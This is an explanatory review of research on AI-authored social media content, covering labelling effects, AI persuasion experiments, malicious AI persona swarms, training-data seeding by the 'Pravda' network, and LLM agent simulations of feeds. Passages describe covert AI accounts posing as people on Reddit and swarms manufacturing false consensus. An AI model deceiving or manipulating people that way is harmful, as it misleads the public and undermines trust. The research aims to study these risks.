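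Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so their test could not distinguish a label that made people doubt everything from one that helped them judge. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, added true claims and human-made images. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the US to judge 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and AI-generated or human-made image.

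| Image | Claim | Effect of labelling the AI images |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people rejected the claim (84.9%, against 82.1% without labels) |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer people believed the claim |
| Human-made | False | More people believed the claim |
| Human-made | True | No detectable change |

Participants seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). That comparison includes a group for whom the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts, because real labelling will never be perfect. The instructions asked everyone to identify false claims, which probably explains why participants who saw no labels rejected 82% of the false claims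 that came with AI images. People who aren't looking for false claims might respond more strongly to a label, or might not notice it.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured more directly whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and labelled three of those six for two of the three groups. Labelled images lost 0.27 SD of perceived authenticity, and unlabelled ones gained roughly 0.05 SD.

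In that experiment, labelling reduced the total credibility of the AI images, because the three labelled ones lost far more than the three unlabelled ones gained. Labelling could have the opposite effect on a platform that labels only one AI image in ten. For every labelled image that lost 0.27 SD, nine unlabelled ones would gain 0.05 SD each, or 0.45 SD in total. This assumes that unlabelled images gain as much credibility when labels are rare as when they are common, which may not be true.

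Labels on text have a similar side effect. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI involvement made correct science posts seem less credible.

But labels do less to make an argument less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made readers less interested in the policy a text described but did not significantly change their support for it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans.

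These results are consistent with each other if people use the label to judge evidence but not arguments. A photograph is evidence that a protest happened only if a camera took it, but an argument against the city's car charge, such as its cost to night-shift workers, is equally strong whoever wrote it. If people do use labels this way, labels should reduce the persuasive effect of fabricated pictures more than that of AI-written campaign text.

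### What labels do to engagement

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked how likely participants were to share, like or comment on the post. The plain "AI-generated" label had little effect on these answers. For sharing, the estimates were −0.04 SD and −0.07 SD in the two experiments, and neither was significant. The intervals extend to −0.15 and −0.18 SD, so a modest drop is still possible. Adding detail to a label may not affect engagement much either. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports a test with 105 people in which more detailed labels seemed more transparent but did not change engagement with AI-generated images.

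*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026) tested labels on Instagram profiles in two experiments, with 325 and 371 participants. The labels described the content as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Both AI labels lowered engagement, especially with emotional content. Disclosing the use of AI later improved people's emotional response to AI-enhanced content, but not to fully AI-generated content.

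Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their different comparisons. Wittenberg and colleagues compared an AI label with no label, while the Instagram researchers compared it with a label that credited a human. If "human-created" makes content more appealing, part of the gap comes from that label. The subject matter also differed. People may not care who made a stranger's picture of a fake news event, but someone looking through a creator's profile is partly responding to the creator.

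Evidence from TikTok supports that second explanation. According to a summary in Prolific's research index, Carney, Riveros and Tully analysed engagement data from the platform and found that AI disclosures reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on platforms' labelling duties in the EU, warns that such losses could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI.

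### Distrust without persuasion

AI-authored content can also affect people whom no AI-authored post has persuaded of anything, because they know that such content exists.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, showed a randomly chosen group of readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* material on how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers became more concerned about misinformation (0.3 SD) and trusted the news less (0.1 SD), including the newspaper itself. But their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which the researchers equate to about a third fewer cancellations. That implies only about 3% of subscribers would otherwise have left.

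The researchers suggest that people value a reliable source more when they think the alternatives are getting worse, even if they trust it less than before. The warning looked harmful to the newspaper in the trust survey but helpful in the visitor logs, so either measure alone would have been misleading. Unlike most studies in this section, this one measured behaviour for months, but it tested the effect of one warning, not of daily contact with AI content.

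Readers can also become suspicious of the outlet. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating the picture's source. Participants could then sign up for the site's newsletter.

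Neither the picture nor the label detectably changed sign-ups on average. Sign-up rates ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups, and the study could rule out only changes larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Participants were also bad at telling which picture they had seen. Asked afterwards, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said that AI had made it, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the unlabelled AI image.

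People's beliefs about whether AI had made the picture mattered more than its actual origin. Those who thought AI had made it were about 10 points less likely to sign up and rated the outlet lower, even when the photograph was real.

Adena and colleagues also report that an AI image led to about 10 points more sign-ups than a photograph did among people who misidentified the picture, and about 10 points fewer among people who identified it correctly. Both results reflect the gap in sign-ups between people who thought the picture was real and people who thought it was AI, because those who misidentified the AI image thought it was real and those who misidentified the photograph thought it was AI. Among people who held the same belief, sign-ups did not differ systematically between the two pictures.

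The researchers also could not randomise belief. Readers who already disliked the article or the outlet may have been quicker to call its photograph fake, and everyone answered the question about AI just before rating the outlet. The researchers therefore used the randomly assigned label on the AI image as an instrumental variable. People whom the label led to suspect AI rated the outlet lower, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to interpret. This is because the label raised the share who called the AI image AI by only 6 percentage points. If that belief lowered a person's chance of signing up by 10 points, the overall sign-up rate would fall by only 0.6 points, far too little for this study to detect.

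Exposure to bots can make people overestimate even more how common bots are. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked participants to sort twenty social media profiles into bots and people, without feedback. Participants' average estimate of the share of social media accounts that were bots rose from 31.9% before the task to 37.8% after it, both well above the 9% to 15% that an academic study had estimated for Twitter in 2017. Their confidence in spotting bots fell from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, and support for the strictest regulation rose from 27.1% to 38.6%.

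The study had no control group, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. Participants had also just studied profiles that researchers had picked for the purpose, and may have generalised from them.

### AI as a persuader

Another group of studies measures how far AI text moves opinions when people do read it. In the early work, AI persuaded people about as well as humans did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 SD between AI and human persuaders (p = 0.53, which implies an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.08 SD). Because the comparison was with human text rather than no text, the small difference doesn't mean that the AI had no effect. Four of the studies used single messages, mostly by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the other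 three used conversations. Results varied widely between the studies.

Newer models do better, at least in conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On one issue, whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, so some of its advantage may reflect longer exposure. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

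The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three, the partner argued for a position on a British policy issue, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000.

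| Persuader | Average words per message | Gain in agreement over a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | – | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | – | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | – | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 59 | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | about 9.7 points |
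| AI without limits | 294 | 12.9 points |

None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. If answers had an SD of 30 points, as in the car-charge example, the AI's shift would be 0.43 SD, several times larger than most effects in the feed experiments.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. When the researchers held its messages to about 55 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all types of persuader, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

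The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over a neutral chat, and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not detectable. If the AI's effect shrank by the same proportion each month over the median ten months, its half-life was between two and five months. The researchers measured only the start and end, so the effect may instead have faded faster at first and more slowly later. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable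 effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

### From a conversation to a post in a feed

These numbers come from conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. In a typical six-turn conversation, the AI wrote about 1,760 words. Piccardi's participants on X viewed 158 posts in about 44 minutes a day, or 17 seconds per post, including any time spent replying, and many users scroll faster. At a normal reading speed, 17 seconds is enough for about 70 words, so reading the AI's side of one conversation would take as long as those participants spent on about 25 posts.

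Judging by the claim counts, a single post might have little of this effect. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12, about a third as many, reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. If each further cut to a third removed about 4 more points, a message with one claim would have almost no effect. This estimate goes far beyond the data, since no version of the AI made so few claims, and the limits on the AI changed its speed as well as its length. Very short messages can still have some effect in a survey, as the blunt comments in Donati and Song's study did.

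A conversation partner can also respond to a person's specific objections, while a post has to make the same case to everyone. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. When Askari and colleagues' bots replied to Twitter users who had not agreed to take part, fewer than 1% of the replies got an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues say that sustained conversations of this kind would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that in mass persuasion the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

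The results carry over best to places where users choose to argue, such as threads on X where they debate Grok. On r/ChangeMyView, the Zurich team's covert accounts wrote comments with a median length of 226 words, not far below the unconstrained AI's 294. When a user keeps replying in such a thread, the AI has much the same conditions as in the laboratory, except that the user is unpaid and usually takes fewer turns.

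Controlled tests could also underestimate the influence of AI-written posts in a feed. Most measure one sitting, while a user may see the same AI-written claim from several accounts over several months. Hackenburg and colleagues call for studies of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, because theirs can't show whether a second conversation adds as much as the first.

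## Effects that pass between users, and attempts to simulate them

Most of the experiments described so far change one person's feed, leave her friends' feeds alone, and then compare her with people in a control group. The comparison works only if changing her feed affects nobody else. On a social platform the change often affects other people too, because users repost what they read, copy what does well and judge what is normal from what others write.

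### When the control group sees the post too

Suppose researchers show an AI-authored post attacking the planned car charge to a random half of 10,000 residents of the city, and everyone who reads it lowers their support by 3 points out of 100. If nobody passes the post on, support falls by 3 points in the treated half and doesn't change in the control half, so the experiment measures the effect correctly. But some treated residents may repost it, and their friends in the control half may read the repost and lower their support by 3 points too.

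| Control residents who see a repost | Fall in treated half | Fall in control half | Measured effect | Average fall across the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| All | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

In the second row, reposting cuts the measured effect by 40% and raises the post's total effect on the city by 40%. In the third, the post has changed everyone's opinion, but the measured effect is zero. Statisticians call it interference when one user's treatment changes another user's outcome. Interference can also make the measured effect too large, for example if control residents found the repost so crude that they became more favourable to the charge.

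Most posts get few reposts, so interference between users is probably negligible for the typical AI-authored post, but it could account for most of the effect of the few that spread. In 2020, reshares by outsiders gave the covert network Rally Forge about ten times the audience that its own accounts reached.

One remedy is to randomise clusters of users who mostly interact with each other, so that reposts tend to stay within the treatment group or the control group. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how they do this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with hundreds of millions of users. They map follows, messages, likes, comments and shares between users, and an algorithm divides the map into clusters with few links between them. They suggest capping each cluster at 0.1% to 1% of all users, so that one huge community can't unbalance the groups.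 In a test of a sharing strategy, much less of the effect spread to the control group than when they randomised individuals. The estimates are less precise, though, because people in the same cluster tend to behave alike and the experiment has fewer independent units.

### What ranking teaches the people who post

Clusters of users can contain reposts, but not a change in what people write across the whole platform. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking causes such a change. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the messages available to everyone gradually shift.

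X's published ranking weights show how this could work. Under the 2023 weights, a post that provoked replies could outrank a better-liked one. If campaigners noticed this and began writing posts to start arguments, feeds could be more argumentative a year later, even for people who use the chronological tab, because the same people write the posts in both tabs. An experiment comparing the two tabs that year might find no difference in attitudes, since both groups would be reading posts written to suit the algorithm. Clementson uses this reasoning to explain how mixed findings on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the wider system.

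AI could make it faster to work out what the ranking rewards. A person might take months, while software can publish a hundred versions of a post and keep the ones that do well.

The argument is plausible but compatible with any null result, so null results can't count as evidence for it. It has three steps: ranking favours some messages, authors adapt, and the adapted supply changes readers. The experiments on X support the first. Testing the second requires randomising authors instead of readers. A platform could rank one random group's posts with a lower weight on replies, leave the ranking of everyone else's posts unchanged, and compare what the two groups write several months later. If authors adapt to ranking, the first group should write fewer provocative posts. Min and colleagues report that platforms already run two-sided experiments that treat senders and receivers separately. But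 authors also copy each other, so interference would shrink this difference too.

X's decision to lower the reply weight in the weights it published in August 2026 also allows a test. If Clementson is right, accounts that were active before the change should become less argumentative over the following months. Researchers would need to follow the same accounts, because the average post could also change if quarrelsome users left. News events would distort a before-and-after comparison, so a similar platform that didn't change its ranking would be a useful control. The third link is the hardest to test, because researchers would need to survey readers in whole communities or countries with different ranking rules. Nobody has yet published such a test for AI-authored posts.

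### Personas that imitate a majority

A second argument about whole communities concerns covert AI accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision and work across platforms. The main worry is "synthetic consensus", in which the agents plant the same view in many separate communities, each in the local idiom, and like each other's posts. Readers who take their cue from their peers then change their minds because everyone else seems to have done so.

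A few AI personas could be enough to reverse the apparent majority in a small thread. If ten residents discuss the car charge, six for it and four against, and five AI personas join to oppose it, nine of the fifteen voices are now against. The thread has gone from 60% in favour to 60% against, though no resident has changed their mind.

Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' crawlers will collect them as training data. Their other examples are forecasts: one operator running thousands of personas, millions of small experiments on what works, and agents that stay in a community long enough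 to change its norms. They describe the routes from these capabilities to political harm as "conditional claims" that depend on platform design and moderation. None of the recorded cases shows AI personas changing a community's beliefs about what most of its members think.

Most known campaigns have had small audiences. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the limits of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, constraints that AI removes. On Facebook in 2020, though, networks with more accounts did not reliably reach more people, so adding personas alone may not increase reach.

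Low reach is good evidence that known campaigns did not sway the public at large, but weak evidence that campaigns aimed at small groups failed. A campaign that took over a hundred threads, each with fifteen participants, might collect only a few tens of thousands of views and would look like a failure if judged by reach.

Studies with human-written posts give the mechanism some support. In Donati and Song's survey, opposing comments changed both attitudes and Democrats' sense of what others thought, while the Bluesky experiment detectably changed only participants' sense of what others thought. People's perceptions of majority opinion may therefore be easier to change than their own opinions, and a direct test of the swarm argument would have to measure both.

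### Measuring groups, and randomising them

An average can hide changes in a group. If one resident's support for the charge moves from 20 to 50 and another's moves from 80 to 50, the average stays the same but their disagreement disappears. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) describes an experiment designed around such group outcomes. A version of it appeared in 2026 at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference.

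First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics, such as gender-neutral bathrooms and whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Then 1,000 new participants reported their beliefs before and after reading three of the arguments on each topic. A randomly assigned rule, one of five, selected the arguments. One rule selected arguments at random, and another selected those with the most votes of any kind. A personalised rule selected arguments popular with the participant's own political side. A "bridging" rule favoured arguments that liberals and conservatives liked equally, and an "intelligence-based" rule favoured arguments that the other side liked and the participant's own side tended to skip.

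The personalised rule left people more polarised and less accurate than any other rule did, although they rated its posts favourably. The bridging and intelligence-based rules helped on some topics. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes the effects as highly topic-specific, with neither of these two rules best in every situation.

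Burton and colleagues randomised individuals rather than whole groups. They formed the groups afterwards, by drawing 10,000 samples of 100 people from the roughly 200 in each condition. Any two samples share about 50 members, so they are far from independent. For this reason, Burton and colleagues didn't run ordinary significance tests, which would have given ever smaller p-values as they drew more samples. Group members also never saw each other's revised beliefs or reposted anything to each other, so the study measures a group outcome without the interaction that causes interference.

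*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) is a closer example of a group-level design. It mixed people and AI agents in a task where partners gradually agree on how to describe abstract shapes. The researchers recruited 127 people from Chinese universities and varied the share of agents from 0% to 75%. The five conditions that tested this share had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants, which fits one group of 24 per condition, with agents making up the rest. If so, comparing any two shares means comparing just two groups, and one unusually stubborn or agreeable group could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Agreeing on how to describe a shape is also very different from agreeing on a policy.

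Group experiments are expensive for this reason. Møller's study of AI writing tools needed 680 people to get about 25 groups per tool.

### Estimating an intervention from old data

Researchers who can't randomise groups sometimes try to calculate what would have happened. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, released in October, do this with Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. They track how often ordinary users retweeted politicians and news outlets, and split each count into two stages:

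Expected retweets = posts viewed × share of those posts from the account × probability of retweeting each one

The first two terms measure exposure and the third measures engagement. If a user views 200 posts in a month, 10% of them from one newspaper, and retweets 5% of that newspaper's posts, the expected number of retweets is one. A change to the ranking algorithm alters the 10%, while a campaign that teaches people to spot manipulation alters the 5%.

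Pisani and colleagues estimate the terms from the previous month. They assume that users who retweeted more also viewed more, that the algorithm showed people accounts that similar users had retweeted, and that people keep roughly the same habits. Six adjustable parameters control how strongly each factor counts. In 54 of 55 months, the fitted model predicted the month better than a copy of the previous month did. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. They then changed the parameters to simulate interventions.

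| Simulated change, applied to all users | Retweets per user per month | Diversity of accounts retweeted (0 to 1) | Segregation of audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos teaching people to spot manipulation | −1.6 | −0.001 | no clear change |
| Prompts to think about accuracy | −0.3 | −0.0002 | no clear change |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| A ranking the researchers designed | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

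The chronological feed spread attention over more accounts and made audiences overlap more. Comparing individual users would miss these network-wide effects.

The weak point is the separation of exposure from engagement, because Twitter's data showed retweets but not views. Twenty views with a 5% chance of a retweet and ten views with a 10% chance give the same expected number of retweets, so separating the two depends heavily on assumptions. The result for the chronological feed also depends on how Pisani and colleagues defined that feed. Simulated users saw posts only from accounts they had retweeted the month before, and viewed as many posts as usual. On Facebook and Instagram, real users who got a chronological feed spent much less time on the platform.

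The sample is also narrow, because it includes only people who retweeted at least once in every month of a year. That was between about 7,400 and 9,400 people at a time, out of at least 60,000 active in any month. None of the three outcomes measures belief.

A platform could fix the first problem by replacing the guessed views with its own logs, and then estimate how engagement would change if it showed fewer AI-authored posts. It still couldn't use the method to test Clementson's argument, because Pisani and colleagues hold constant what the accounts post and don't let an effect on one user spread to others or carry over into later months.

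### Feeds populated by language models

Simulations can let all of these things vary. In an agent-based model, simulated users follow rules and researchers observe the results. Recent versions replace the rules with a language model, which is given a feed and a description of a person and predicts what that person would do.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social media platform with 500 agents based on respondents to a large American election survey. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to choose the agents' actions. At each of 10,000 steps, a random agent posts about a news headline, reposts something or follows someone. Each agent's timeline holds five posts from accounts it follows and five popular posts from accounts it doesn't follow.

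The simulated network came to resemble common descriptions of real ones. Agents mostly followed their own party. The top 10% of accounts had 75% to 80% of the followers, and more partisan accounts had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms in deliberately extreme versions:

- A chronological feed sharply reduced inequality in followers and reposts, but strengthened the link between extremity and influence.
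- Showing less of the most reposted content reduced inequality by less and didn't change anything else measurably.
- Showing more posts from the other party had little effect.
- Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts weakened the link between partisanship and attention and slightly increased following across party lines, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Hiding follower and repost counts barely changed the network.
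- Hiding users' biographies barely changed it either.

They conclude that the problems may lie in the way reposting builds the follower network, more than in the algorithm, and describe the results as a starting point for further inquiry, not as definitive. Their claim that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms goes further than the design allows, because half of every baseline timeline was popular content from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. The chronological version is a fairer test of that claim, and in it party segregation remained but much of the inequality disappeared.

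*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks how opinions spread between LLM agents. Its networks copy the follow links among 18 to 42 real Twitter accounts. One agent argues for a policy, or two argue opposite sides, and the others read, post and repost for ten rounds. After each round, every agent answers the same seven-option question, and its answer is converted into a score from 0 (against) to 1 (for). The study covers 4,400 simulations with four models and 55 policy statements.

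With two rival persuaders, each post an agent saw directly from a persuader was associated with a small shift towards that persuader's side, and these shifts totalled 0.16 to 0.32 over ten rounds. Posts that arrived through another agent were associated with smaller shifts, totalling 0.015 to 0.053 for the persuader arguing against the policy. So agents with no instruction to persuade anyone still passed on some influence, which is a small-scale form of interference. With only one persuader, many agents moved towards its position, but the number of its posts they had seen hardly predicted how far they moved.

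When both sides argued in the simulation, the agents ended up close to the answer the underlying model gives when asked the question without context. A simulated debate on the car charge would therefore tend to end near the model's default answer, whatever the city's residents think. The agents also rarely wrote that they had changed their minds, even when their scores had moved. If people also rarely say so, studies that infer beliefs from posts will miss changes, but the study has no human data to show whether they do.

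### Checking a simulation against people

One way to validate these models is to check that they reproduce familiar patterns, as Larooij and Törnberg did with their platform. A more demanding check is whether an intervention has the same effect on agents as on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tried this in November in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They gave 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents feeds of 40 real tweets. In some feeds, two or four additional news posts replaced other tweets. They compared the results with a field experiment in which Yu and colleagues had nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news.

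| | Rise in news as a share of the feed | Rise in news as a share of activity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 12.0 points | 16.3 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two news posts | 4.9 points | 6.6 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts | 9.9 points | 11.0 points | 1.11 |

Li and colleagues interpret the ratios as close agreement, though they note that the raw effects differ and that watching a video isn't the same as liking a tweet. The agreement is less impressive when the agents are compared with a program that likes posts at random. The news share of that program's activity would rise by as much as the news share of its feed, giving a ratio of 1.0. The agents that got four news posts have a ratio closer to 1.0 than to the people's ratio.

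The most striking result in the same study was not checked against human behaviour. Moving the two news posts to the top of the feed raised engagement with news about sevenfold compared with leaving them in random positions. But 70% of the control agents' reactions went to the first three posts, whatever those posts were about. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the agents received all 40 tweets as one long prompt, and language models are known to treat the beginning of a long input differently. Li and colleagues therefore warn against trusting the size of this effect.

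A simulation can also match human behaviour by chance because of how its prompts are formatted. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if both cooperate. They described the same personality to the agent as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. The format alone changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by only one point with another model. A researcher who tried only one format and happened to match human behaviour would not know that the match was luck. Ye and colleagues recommend more checking for claims that explain why something happens than for exploring ideas, and the most for claims that recommend a policy.

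A match on one measure doesn't justify causal claims about people, because different processes can produce the same pattern, as the random clicker shows. A language model's training data also probably includes many descriptions of echo chambers, so a simulated echo chamber may be recalled from that data. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) cites this data leakage as a reason to inspect how a simulated answer is produced as well as the answer itself.

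Simulated samples also tend to vary less than real ones and to miss differences between subgroups, according to research reviewed in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026). This is a serious flaw here because a small minority of users accounts for most exposure to covert networks and untrustworthy sources. A simulation could represent the average user accurately but include nobody like the 1% who see most of this material. Even if a model matches people's likes, that doesn't show that it matches their beliefs.

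The agents are more credible stand-ins for AI accounts than for people, because they are AI themselves. Schroeder and colleagues propose running swarms of them on synthetic networks to test whether detection software catches them. This requires no assumptions about how people think, unless the simulation also includes human victims.

For claims about people, Li and colleagues suggest running the simulation before the human experiment, so that the model can't recall the experiment's results. The test would be more informative if the researchers also published a forecast from a crude baseline, such as the random clicker, and predicted a change in belief as well as in engagement.

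## How to design a test of AI-authored posts, with worked numbers

To decide how many people to recruit for a test of AI-authored posts, researchers first have to guess the size of the effect. Across a population, that size depends on how many people see the posts as well as how persuasive the posts are. The December 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated on persuasiveness, although exposure varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

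### From one impression to a whole population

A multiplication captures the argument:

Population effect = share of people reached × impressions per person reached × effect per impression × share of the effect that persists

The covert networks Meta found on Facebook in 2020 reached 14.85% of active adult users in the United States, who each saw 4.76 of the posts on average. We can use these figures for the first two terms. Nobody has measured the effect of a single impression in an ordinary feed, so suppose it is 0.01 SD and does not fade. The people reached would then shift by 4.76 × 0.01 ≈ 0.048 SD, and the average user by 0.1485 × 0.048 ≈ 0.007 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 30, that is 1.4 points among those reached and 0.2 points across all users.

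Earlier experiments give a rough check on the 0.01. In Donati and Song's survey, which showed participants every comment, six hostile comments moved attitudes by 0.12 SD, or 0.02 SD each. Piccardi and colleagues added about 28 hostile posts to people's feeds over a week, which lowered their warmth towards the other party by 2.5 points. That is about 0.003 SD per post if the ratings had an SD of 30. The two studies measured different attitudes, so they only show that 0.01 is not absurd.

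By this formula, an operator who used AI to make every post twice as persuasive would raise the population effect from 0.007 to 0.014 SD. Using AI to get ten times as many impressions instead would raise it to 0.07 SD.

### When impressions do not add up

The formula multiplies averages, which assumes that each impression has the same effect on everyone. In the Facebook data, the most exposed 1% of users saw about 38 posts each and the other viewers about 2.3. If posts stop having an effect after the fifth, the heavy viewers shift by 0.05 SD instead of 0.38 SD, and the population effect roughly halves, to 0.004 SD. The population effect falls by a similar amount if the heavy viewers already agreed with the posts and could not be persuaded further.

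Repetition can also push people in opposite directions. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to read with repetition and became more likely to support climate action. People who viewed it unfavourably found the messages exhausting and became less likely to support climate action. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even if every impression had an effect.

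The share of the effect that persists is the hardest term to estimate. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments on how long the effects of partisan news last. In two of them, run in July 2021, Americans read articles or watched a clip arguing for or against breaking up big technology companies, while a control group got material about food. Participants said which of nine companies the government should break up, immediately afterwards and again about a week later.

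| Material | Change in companies chosen, immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News articles (against) | −0.21 | about 0 |
| MSNBC articles (for) | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox News video (against) | −0.31 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| MSNBC video (for) | +0.49 | +0.23 |

The share of the effect that persisted therefore ranged from almost none to more than all of it. Some of that spread is chance, because only 38% of the people in the article experiment and 54% in the video experiment answered the second survey. Baum and colleagues also cite a study of newspaper opinion pieces in which the effects halved within ten days and then held for up to a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI conversations they tested had kept about 15% of their effect (95% interval roughly 3% to 26%) after a median of ten months.

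How long a test should run depends on how quickly the effect of the posts fades. Suppose a resident sees five AI-authored posts a week against the city's car charge, each shifting her view by 0.01 SD, and the effect has a half-life of two weeks. Her total shift levels off at about 0.14 SD, when the effect lost each week equals the effect added by new posts, and a seven-week test would capture about 90% of it. If the half-life were two to five months, so that 3% to 26% of the effect survived for ten months, the same test would capture about two-fifths to a fifth of the eventual shift.

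### How many people a test needs

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find, by convention 80% of the time. For two equal groups and an effect of d SD, the usual rule is:

People per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

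| Effect | Where an effect of this size appears | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | Switching on X's algorithm; hostile comments in a survey | 1,090 |
| 0.048 SD | People reached, in the worked example | 6,800 |
| 0.03 SD | Quitting Facebook, on affective polarization | 17,400 |
| 0.007 SD | All users, in the worked example | over 300,000 |

A baseline survey reduces the required sample. If people's answers before and after the test have a correlation of r, researchers can subtract what the first answer predicts, which multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, it falls from 17,400 to about 8,900.

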